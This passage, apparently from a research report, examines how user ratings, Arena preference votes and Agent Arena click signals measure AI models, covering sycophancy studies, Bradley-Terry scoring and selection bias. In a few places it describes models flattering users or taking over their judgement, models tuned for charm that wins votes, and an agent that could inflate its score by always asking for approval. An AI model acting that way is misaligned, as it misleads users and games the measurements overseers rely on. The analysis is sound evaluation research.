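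The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when users had apparently acted on the AI's moral judgements or personal advice. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

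Part of that fall is built into the comparison, because the classifier often identified such cases by the user's regret. The more informative exception is the users who had come to believe something false and sometimes acted on it. Their ratings were still above average, and most of them went on believing it. A later rating can therefore correct an early one only if the user has found out what went wrong. These comparisons are also between different conversations, so they can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

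Companies often train AI models using a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, instead of training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. Picking answers this way neither substantially increased nor substantially reduced the share that took over the user's judgement. The honesty and harmlessness criteria may have offset users' preference for such answers.

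A randomized trial can follow users until they have acted. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

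The researchers also asked at that point whether following the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it rated this about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about their hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice, or a wish to give the expected answer. Without that comparison, a company might conclude from the gap that its advice works. Asking for a rating after a few weeks is better than asking for an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it still requires a control group.

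In education, exams provide an independent measure of the outcome. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. Practice scores therefore ranked the two AI products correctly but wrongly suggested that both were far better than practising without AI.

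### Where feedback tracked benefit

Some feedback in these experiments did match later outcomes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, half of the people who asked GPT-4o for advice got a version with access to personal details they had given earlier. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Those who followed it reported a somewhat larger benefit, and the group as a whole had slightly better well-being at follow-up. A company choosing between the two versions by later ratings would have made the right choice. Even the immediate answers had some value, since people who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so.

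The wording of the question also matters. In the four-week trial of warm and cold models, Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful each conversation had been. Warmth raised that rating by only 0.2 points out of 100, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the result was stable all month. This fits the lack of any health benefit much better than the engagement ratings do. But flattery did raise helpfulness ratings in the three-week study. Helpfulness ratings may therefore be useful for testing a change of tone but not a change in how readily the model agrees.

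Short-term gains in well-being can also be real. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative topics, though it leaves open whether the effect lasts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes an experiment comparing people who talked to a companion every day for a week with a control group who had no chatbot. The conclusion in its title is compatible with the finding that heavy users became less lonely during a break, because a chatbot may relieve loneliness on the day while gradually replacing some of the contact with people that would prevent it.

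First impressions can also be too harsh. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over repeated sessions, people were initially less inclined to take advice from a chatbot that had personal information from a survey than from an ordinary one. The initial difference of 0.39 points shrank by about 0.05 points per session, and at that rate it would disappear after about eight sessions. A company that tested this kind of personalization only in single conversations might have dropped it.

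## How preference votes become a model ranking, and what it measures

Companies can test new models on their own users, but anyone comparing models from different companies needs another source of feedback. The best-known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023. It ranks models by preference votes, in which users choose between two anonymous answers to the same prompt.

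The site picks the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so voters can't go by reputation. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), users can continue the conversation with both models before they vote, and they can choose a winner, declare a tie or say that "both are bad". Voting is optional, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes, so the ranking reflects only the answers that users chose to judge.

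### From votes to scores

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, which is a rating fitted to all the votes at once. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a voter prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. It gives these chances of winning:

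| Gap in score | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

A model that leads by 10 points would win about 514 of 1,000 votes against its rival, which few users would notice.

Arena chooses the scores that make the votes it received most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, and B beats model C in 64%. A then scores 100 points above B, and B scores 100 above C. The formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no votes have compared them directly. If they have been compared and A won only 60%, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, so Arena's scores fit them only approximately.

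Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scores can't show whether answers are good in absolute terms. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed about 129,000 English-language votes from two periods. The share of "both are bad" votes fell from 18.8% in the summer of 2024 to 11.4% in April to July 2025, but if all models improved equally, their scores would not change.

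The number of votes limits how precise a score can be. Between evenly matched models, one point of score changes the chance of winning by only 0.14 percentage points. Ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents, the standard error of a score based on $n$ votes is therefore about

$$\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

The standard error is 11 points with 1,000 votes and 3.5 with 10,000. A 95% interval of ±5 points takes about 18,500 votes. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

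For this reason, Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose four models have scores of 1505, 1500, 1492 and 1480, each ±6. The second model's interval runs from 1494 to 1506, which overlaps with the intervals of the first and third models but not the fourth, so its rank is 2 and its rank spread is 1 to 3. Someone choosing between the second model and either the first or the third could treat the two as tied and decide on price or speed.

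### Which voters, which prompts, and when

The intervals account only for random variation in the votes from a given mix of voters and prompts, and both the voters and the prompts are unusual. Caoui describes Arena's users as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English-language conversations he studied, while their share among ChatGPT users fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025.

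The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on mathematics and coding prompts, but only 45% of votes on everything else. When mathematics and coding make up 21% of votes, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B. If their share rose to 40%, A would win 51% and rank above B, though neither model had changed. Arena also ranks models by category, so a company that wants a coding assistant can use the coding ranking instead of the overall one.

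The mix of prompts changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena also changed the mix itself in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These conversations have longer and harder prompts and more coding, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

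People also want different things from a model. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate model rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. The correlation between a person's Bradley-Terry ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. These users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. By the formula above, a score based on six votes has a standard error of about 140 points. Rankings that noisy would have a low correlation with the overall ranking even if everyone had identical tastes. Scoring the same votes with Elo, an older method that adjusts ratings a little after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43. Because the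 result depends so much on the scoring method, it is weak evidence about users' tastes.

There is better evidence that the best model varies from prompt to prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports that differences between models' averages explain only 9% of the variation in the judged accuracy of their answers. Most of the variation was between answers from the same model. Caoui found that voters favour models that score highly on coding benchmarks when the task is mathematics or coding, but tend to like them less for writing and casual conversation. An overall score averages over these differences, so it is more useful for choosing which models to try than for predicting which one will do a particular job best.

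### What retiring models does to the scores

Arena also decides which models to compare and how often. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the start-up Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

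Showing a model more often makes its score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to comparisons involving models that appear often. Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets.

That can't hold for a retired model if the prompts change, because the model has no votes on the new prompts to weight more heavily. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind, but only 20% on the second. Most early comparisons used the first kind of task and most later ones used the second. When D stayed throughout, the scores reflected both D's losses to B and its wins. When D retired halfway, B kept its early wins and avoided most of the later losses, and the order of the four models changed. The win rates in the simulation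 were invented, so the effect on Arena's actual ranking is unknown.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. The best-known finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, is that developers tested 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google there between January and March 2025. Meta tested its models shortly before releasing Llama 4, and one of them then entered the public ranking in second place, according to the paper's abstract. The other models' scores stayed private.

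Choosing the best of several private scores exaggerates a model's quality for the same reason that companies overestimate the changes they launch. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten such scores will on average be 15 points too high:

$$E[\text{highest of ten}] = \text{true score} + 1.54 \times 10$$

If Arena then collected new votes on the winner and used only those, the expected error would be zero. If it pooled them with the old votes, the error would shrink gradually. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes, so 1,200 new votes would halve the error to 8 points, and 10,800 new votes would reduce it to 1.5.

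Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match.)

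The paper discloses that most of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors.

Arena disputed much of the paper in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The main points were:

- The policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use it. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.
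- The simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By Arena's own calculation, the gain from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would be about 11 points, and it would disappear as new votes arrived.
- The scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no evidence of a real difference.
- Open models had received 40.9% of the comparisons, compared with the 8.8% that Arena attributed to the paper.

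The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training code isn't. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena's figure of 11 points also looks about right. By the formula above, the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes each, or 12 if a third of the votes were ties. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable, since each score has a margin of error of about 21 points. But a developer could still publish the 1069 and discard the 1052, which was the objection.

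The two sides are partly addressing different effects. LMArena's calculation covers the effect of luck, which new votes remove. The simulation assumes that voters really do like some variants more than others, a difference that new votes would confirm. LMArena considers selecting the variant voters like most to be good because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it is good depends on why voters like that variant.

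Suppose a variant's true score is its usefulness plus its charm, which wins votes without helping anyone. The two are unrelated, and across variants usefulness has a standard deviation of 5 points and charm has one of 10. A developer who picks the most popular of ten variants gains 17 points on average, 3 from usefulness and 14 from charm. A million new votes would still show the 17-point gain, but they couldn't show how much of it came from usefulness, because voters reward charm too.

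### What Arena changed, and what it kept

Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. The tag appeared in September 2025 as "preliminary". It now applies to any model that was tested anonymously before its release, until the model has "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the old votes still count afterwards.

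Arena requires a developer whose model gets a score before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it publishes the score whatever the result. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score and limiting the number of private variants, such as to three at a time. Arena still allows several variants "subject to our system's constraints", reports their results only to the developer, and lets the developer withdraw them. A reader who sees a new model at the top therefore doesn't know how many private variants it was chosen from.

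Private testing gives developers data as well as scores, because Arena shares the conversations with them. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help by training three versions of a small Cohere model. On a test set made from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, while the version trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

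LMArena objected that an AI judge decided these comparisons, so they don't show that the model would gain votes on the live site. That is fair, but the pattern is what one would expect from training on a metric, where the model gets better at Arena's prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. Prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

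### Length, tone and position

Voters can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its content, and Arena tries to measure some of them. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, they replaced the gap between two models' scores with

$$(R_i - R_j) + g\,\frac{L_i - L_j}{L_i + L_j}$$

where $L$ is the length of each answer and $g$ is the effect of length in points. The fraction captures relative length, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The votes determine $g$ along with the models' scores.

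Suppose $g$ is 80 and one answer has 300 words while the other has 100. The fraction is 200/400 = 0.5, so the longer answer gets a bonus of 40 points. If the models were otherwise equal, it would win 56% of votes. Subtracting this bonus estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

Li and colleagues did the same for headings, lists and bold text, and found that length mattered most. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the length coefficient was about eight times the heading coefficient. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

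Tone also affects votes. Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer and compared the results with the votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. Controlling for tone and emojis lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

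Models' style has moved in the direction that voters reward. According to Caoui, answers on Arena were twice as long in 2025 as in 2024 and had almost three times as many bold passages, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%. Developers may be optimizing for votes, though reasoning models or ordinary users' requests could also have made answers longer.

The corrections have the same weakness as adjusting for free time in a surrogate index. Li and colleagues point out that length may correlate with quality. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, in which case the correction removes part of a real advantage. They suggest randomized trials of style to settle this. Until such trials are run, it makes sense to check the ranking both with and without style control. A model that ranks high in both has an advantage that length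 and formatting don't explain.

Position bias is easier to deal with. If Arena places models on the left or right at random, each gets the better side about half the time, and any bias mostly cancels out. Caoui's data showed very little bias, with voters choosing the left answer 33.6% of the time and the right one 34.5%.

In the converted chats that Arena began counting in May 2026, however, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to before. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula, but didn't publish their sizes.

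The same-developer advantage doesn't cancel out, because it benefits developers whose models people already use. If it were worth 20 points, a developer whose models handled half of the earlier conversations would gain 10 points on average in these comparisons, and a newcomer would gain nothing. People may have chosen that developer because they like its style, or an answer may read better when it continues in the same style as the earlier ones. If people chose the developer for its style, the correction removes a real preference, but one that depends on which developer's model was already in the chat.

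Response speed may also bias votes. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as for length and formatting. Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models less than expected from their benchmark scores, and attributes this to the wait. The wait should count when a company is choosing a chatbot, because users will experience it too, but not when the company will run the model overnight.

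### Bad votes and close rankings

Some votes don't reflect the quality of the answers, because a voter may click at random, or may recognize a model and vote for it out of loyalty or for money. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter for conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, for example by asking its name. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes. Another filter limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It doesn't report how many bad votes get past these filters.

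Changing a small number of votes can reorder models with close scores. If 30 of a model's 3,000 votes changed from losses to wins, its share of wins would rise by one percentage point and its score by about 7 points, which could move it past several rivals with similar scores. A 100-point lead would be much harder to fake than a 5-point lead. Kargi and Salinas (2026) mention in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that sensitivity to which comparisons happen to be observed is a known problem of leaderboards. Confidence intervals account for random variation in those comparisons, but not for a coordinated voting campaign, which would shift the whole interval.

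### Whether the preferred answer is correct

Even an honest and careful voter may not know whether an answer is true. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and checking every claim takes longer than reading the answer. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of how factual the models' answers were. It sampled about 170,000 comparisons, 130,000 from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard, and checked them in four steps:

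1. Split each answer into separate claims, and keep those that are objective and possible to check on the web.
2. Have AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and adjust these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
3. Average the probabilities for each answer.
4. Treat the answer with the higher average as the winner on factuality, with a larger gap counting as a stronger win.

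The audit covered over 2 million claims. About 87% of the claims on the text leaderboard were true, as were 89% of those on the search leaderboard. Answers on the text leaderboard averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's models also improved steadily in factuality. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same for a year.

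This is the most direct evidence that preference votes are a poor surrogate for accuracy, but it has limits. The checkers are AI systems that may make the same mistakes as the models they check. The check excludes claims that can't be verified on the web, which leaves out most advice and judgement. A correlation between models' scores also doesn't measure how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers to the same question. Votes could be a decent guide to accuracy only when errors are obvious.

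### A ranking that combines votes and facts

Arena used the audit to build a ranking that users can switch on in place of the default one. It fits one score per model to both kinds of result, by minimizing

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores fit one set of results, and $w$ is the weight on factuality, which is 25% unless the user changes it. In the factuality results, A's share of the win over B is

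$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)/T}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability that an answer's claims are true. Arena sets $T$ so that the factuality results vary as much as the votes do. If $T$ were 0.1, an answer with an average of 0.95 would get 73% of a win over one with 0.85.

Some answers contain no checkable claims, perhaps because the model declined to answer. Arena handles them as follows:

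| Claims in the two answers | Result on factuality |
| --- | --- |
| Both make claims | A partial win for the answer with the higher average |
| Only one makes claims, and they are mostly true | Tie |
| Only one makes claims, and they are mostly false | Loss for the answer that makes them |
| Neither makes claims | The comparison counts only as a preference vote |

An answer that makes no claims can therefore never lose on factuality, even to an informative answer whose claims are all true. Averaging also favours short answers. An answer with one true claim beats an answer with nineteen true claims and one false one. A wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose. Arena relies on the votes to counteract the advantage of saying little, since voters dislike answers that avoid the question.

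Arena says that with a 25% weight on factuality, models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable" to reach the top. How true this is depends on how far apart the models are in preference and factuality. If the combined score were a simple weighted average, a 20-point lead in preference would offset a 60-point deficit in factuality. No single weight is correct for every use, either. Someone drafting birthday messages could reasonably set it to zero, while someone answering legal questions might want it far above 25%, especially since legal and government topics had the lowest share of true claims.

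### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Votes take days to accumulate, so Arena has trained a model to predict them. The system, AutoEval, can rank a new model in under an hour. It starts with a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score and which Arena trained on millions of past votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval goes through these steps:

1. Take real prompts from the site, along with the answers that existing models gave.
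2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model, and convert the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. Add these predicted votes to the real votes on the other models, and calculate the Bradley-Terry scores as usual.

Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough real votes arrive.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes through April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Testing on later models is the right approach, for the same reason that companies should test a surrogate on later experiments.

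But a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge answers from Arena in place of voters. The rankings were close to the human ones, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but the scores were off by 28 to 63 points on average. They were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, mainly because the method counted a narrow preference as a full win. Replacing full wins with probabilities, as AutoEval does, reduced the average error to 17.9 points. AutoEval itself seems to be more accurate than that, since Arena reports that most of its scores fall well within the confidence intervals of the real ones.

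The larger problem is that AutoEval is a surrogate for votes, which are themselves a surrogate for usefulness. Arena's validation tested how well AutoEval predicts votes, not how well it predicts usefulness. If voters favor long answers or confident errors, accurate predictions of their votes will also give those answers higher scores. Suppose AutoEval has a correlation of 0.98 with votes, and votes have a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness. AutoEval's correlation with usefulness could then be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66.

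AutoEval also makes it easier to select for whatever voters like. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full live test. A developer might compare 27 variants with live votes but could compare thousands with a reward model. Some variants would win because of the reward model's mistakes, which the live test would later expose. But the live test wouldn't expose a variant that won by appealing to voters without being useful, because it would appeal to voters there too.

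### Adoption and work outcomes

No published study seems to test whether models with higher Arena scores go on to attract more users or help people do better work, though one might exist. The literature on Arena mostly compares votes with other votes, benchmarks or AI judges. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents comes closer to measuring these outcomes because it uses signals from whole working sessions.

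Among studies of chatbots, Caoui's comes closest to linking votes to the value people get from models. He treats votes as evidence of consumer demand and estimates that better models were worth an extra $37 to $53 a month to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025. He reweighted Arena's prompts to match ChatGPT's and used a survey estimate of what AI was worth to people in 2024. He assumes that people value a model in proportion to how they vote, and he had no data on which models they used afterwards or what they accomplished with them.

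His results give some reason to think that votes track ability. Voters tended to prefer models that scored well on standard benchmarks, which test whether answers are right. But the benchmarks use short tasks with known solutions, so this agreement is only a partial check on whether votes track usefulness at work.

Even data on adoption wouldn't settle whether Arena votes measure usefulness. Arena's voters pay nothing and can switch models freely, whereas customers' choices also depend on price, habit and which model comes bundled with their software. Caoui cites a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The study found that users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. If that is common, a model's market share may depend as much on its maker as on its answers, and a correlation between Arena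 scores and market share would be weak evidence that votes measure usefulness.

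## How agent leaderboards measure user-reported task success

Pairwise votes work well for questions that an AI model can answer in one response, but poorly for agents. Building a website, for example, may take an agent dozens of steps and its user an hour of corrections, and few people would supervise two agents at once just to compare them. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, which gives each user a single agent and scores how the work goes. *Agent Arena* (Arena, 2026) describes the method.

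### One session, from request to result

Suppose someone opens Agent Mode on Arena's website and asks for a web page that tracks household spending. The site randomly picks a model to be the "orchestrator", which plans the work and decides which tools to use. The orchestrator can search the web, write files and run commands in bash, a text interface for operating a computer. The user doesn't learn which model it is, even after giving feedback. Arena (2026) says in *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* that hiding the name keeps users focused on the task and makes the evaluation fair.

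The first version of the page has a broken chart, so the user clicks "disapprove" and explains the problem. Two turns later the chart works and the user clicks "approve". Arena offers both buttons on every turn and uses the last click on a task as that task's result, so this task counts as a success. If the user then asks for a budget spreadsheet in the same session, the same model makes it, but the spreadsheet is a new task with its own result.

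Using the last click is sensible because people seldom get exactly what they want from a first draft. But it gives an agent that needed six corrections the same result as one that needed none.

In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, with 17.5% of tasks, followed by research (10.8%), planning and brainstorming (10.6%), and images and video (10.2%). Agents used at least one tool in about three quarters of sessions and ran bash in 41%.

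### From clicks to a score

A model's score is its average outcome minus the average outcome of a baseline, which is normally an equal mix of all the models. Arena's general formula also allows for random variation in other parts of an agent, such as its tools and instructions. So far Arena ranks only orchestrators, and with $M$ models the formula reduces to

$$\tau_t = E[Y(t)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E[Y(m)]$$

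where $Y(t)$ is the outcome a session would have with model $t$. For task completion, $Y$ is 1 for an approved task and 0 for a disapproved one.

The site doesn't assign all models equally often, so Arena weights the sessions. In the notation of Arena, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}$$

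Here $T_i$ is the model in session $i$, $q$ is that model's share of the baseline, and $p_i$ is the probability that the site would assign it to that session. Statisticians call this estimator "self-normalized" because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 sessions:

| Model | Sessions | Success rate | Weight per session | Score |
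| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 70% | 0.56 | +10 |
| B | 300 | 60% | 1.11 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 50% | 3.33 | −10 |

The plain average over all sessions is 65%, because A has most of them. The weights give each model the same total influence, which lowers the average to 60%. Here the weights change only the level of the scores, but they can also change the models' order when assignment rates vary over time. If the site gives a new model to 20% of users in its first week and 2% afterwards, most of the sessions in that model's unweighted average come from the first week.

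Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the scores reflect how agents perform now as new models arrive. This weighting makes the scores somewhat less precise. If the weight of a session halved every four weeks, six months of steady traffic would give about as much precision as 11 weeks of equally weighted sessions.

Arena calculates a score for each signal, then averages the scores. At launch, GPT 5.5 (High) led the 18 models with a "net improvement" of 10.7%, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. Clicks were only one of the five signals in the average, so a score of 10.7% doesn't mean that users approved 10.7 more tasks in every 100.

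### The four signals in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Arena replaced this ranking with the Agent Arena Index, which it said would give "clearer scores and more useful benchmarks". It gives equal weight to four signals:

| Signal | What raises a model's score |
| --- | --- |
| Task completion (formerly "confirmed success") | The user's last click on a task is an approval |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint |
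| Steerability | The user seldom has to correct the agent, and corrections work |
| Bash reliability | Few commands fail because of the agent's own mistakes |

The index launched with a fifth signal that penalized agents for trying to use tools that don't exist, but it no longer includes that signal. Arena identifies praise and complaints in what users type while working, so that the index doesn't depend entirely on buttons.

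### What random assignment secures

If users chose their own models, they would probably give the hardest jobs to the models with the best reputations. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, while a weak model completes 70% and 30%. If four fifths of the strong model's jobs are hard and one fifth of the weak model's are, the strong model completes 56% overall and the weak one 62%. Random assignment prevents this bias by giving both models the same mix of users and opening requests, apart from chance differences.

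Agent leaderboards can compare users' clicks fairly, but they can't establish whether a click means the task succeeded, because users sometimes approve work that has failed.

Random assignment balances only the full set of sessions given to each model. If an analyst keeps only some sessions, and the models influence which ones are kept, the comparison may no longer be fair. This can happen when users leave without clicking.

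### Missing clicks

Suppose model A succeeds in 70% of tasks and model B in 60%. Users who click always approve successes and disapprove failures. A's users click after 10% of successes and 30% of failures, perhaps because A's failures are obvious and annoying. B's users click after 10% of each.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 700 | 600 |
| Approvals | 70 | 60 |
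| Disapprovals | 90 | 40 |
| Approvals as a share of clicks | 44% | 60% |

B appears to be 16 points better, although it is 10 points worse. Random assignment doesn't help, because the imbalance arises after the user has seen the work. In general,

$$\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{disapprovals}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{c_s}{c_f}$$

where $s$ is the true success rate, and $c_s$ and $c_f$ are the shares of successes and failures that get a click. If the ratio $c_s/c_f$ is the same for every model, the levels may be wrong but the order is right. In the example it is one third for A and one for B.

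*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026) observes that people leave feedback when something delights them or, much more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback and 83% after correction. If the feedback was accurate and the correction is right, users were about nine times as likely to respond to a failure as to a success. This would not distort a ranking if the ratio were the same for every model, but models fail in different ways, and users have little reason to complain about a failure that looks like finished work.

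Neither Arena's launch post nor its help page reports how often users click, or how the click rate varies between models. According to the launch post, a task's outcome is the user's final approval or disapproval, which suggests that tasks without a click are excluded. The help page's phrase "how often users confirm the task is done" could also mean approvals as a share of all tasks. By that measure, A scores 7% and B scores 6%, which ranks them correctly. But the measure is reliable only if users of both models are equally likely to click after a success. An agent could also raise its score by ending every reply with a request for approval.

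When a task is complete, Agent Mode asks users to either give feedback or choose "keep working" before they continue. This probably produces more clicks than an optional thumbs-up button. But it gets no feedback from users who download the files and close the page, and some users will click whatever lets them continue.

More data won't solve the problem. If 10% of tasks end in a click, a week with 160,480 tasks and 18 models gives each model about 890 clicks, so its share of approvals has a margin of error of about 3 points. A year of data would shrink that margin, but A's share would still be a misleading 44%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't click, A's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 91%, and B's from 6% to 96%.

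Publishing each model's click rate would be an easy first step. In the example, users click on 16% of A's tasks and 10% of B's, and a gap that large should make readers suspicious of the comparison. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the same total can come from different mixes of successes and failures.

Arena could also follow up on a random sample of the tasks that got no click, by asking the users or checking the work. It would find that about 75% of A's unclicked tasks and 60% of B's succeeded. Combining these with the clicked tasks gives 0.16 × 44% + 0.84 × 75% ≈ 70% for A and 60% for B, which are the true rates. The follow-up would have the same problem if its response rate were low.

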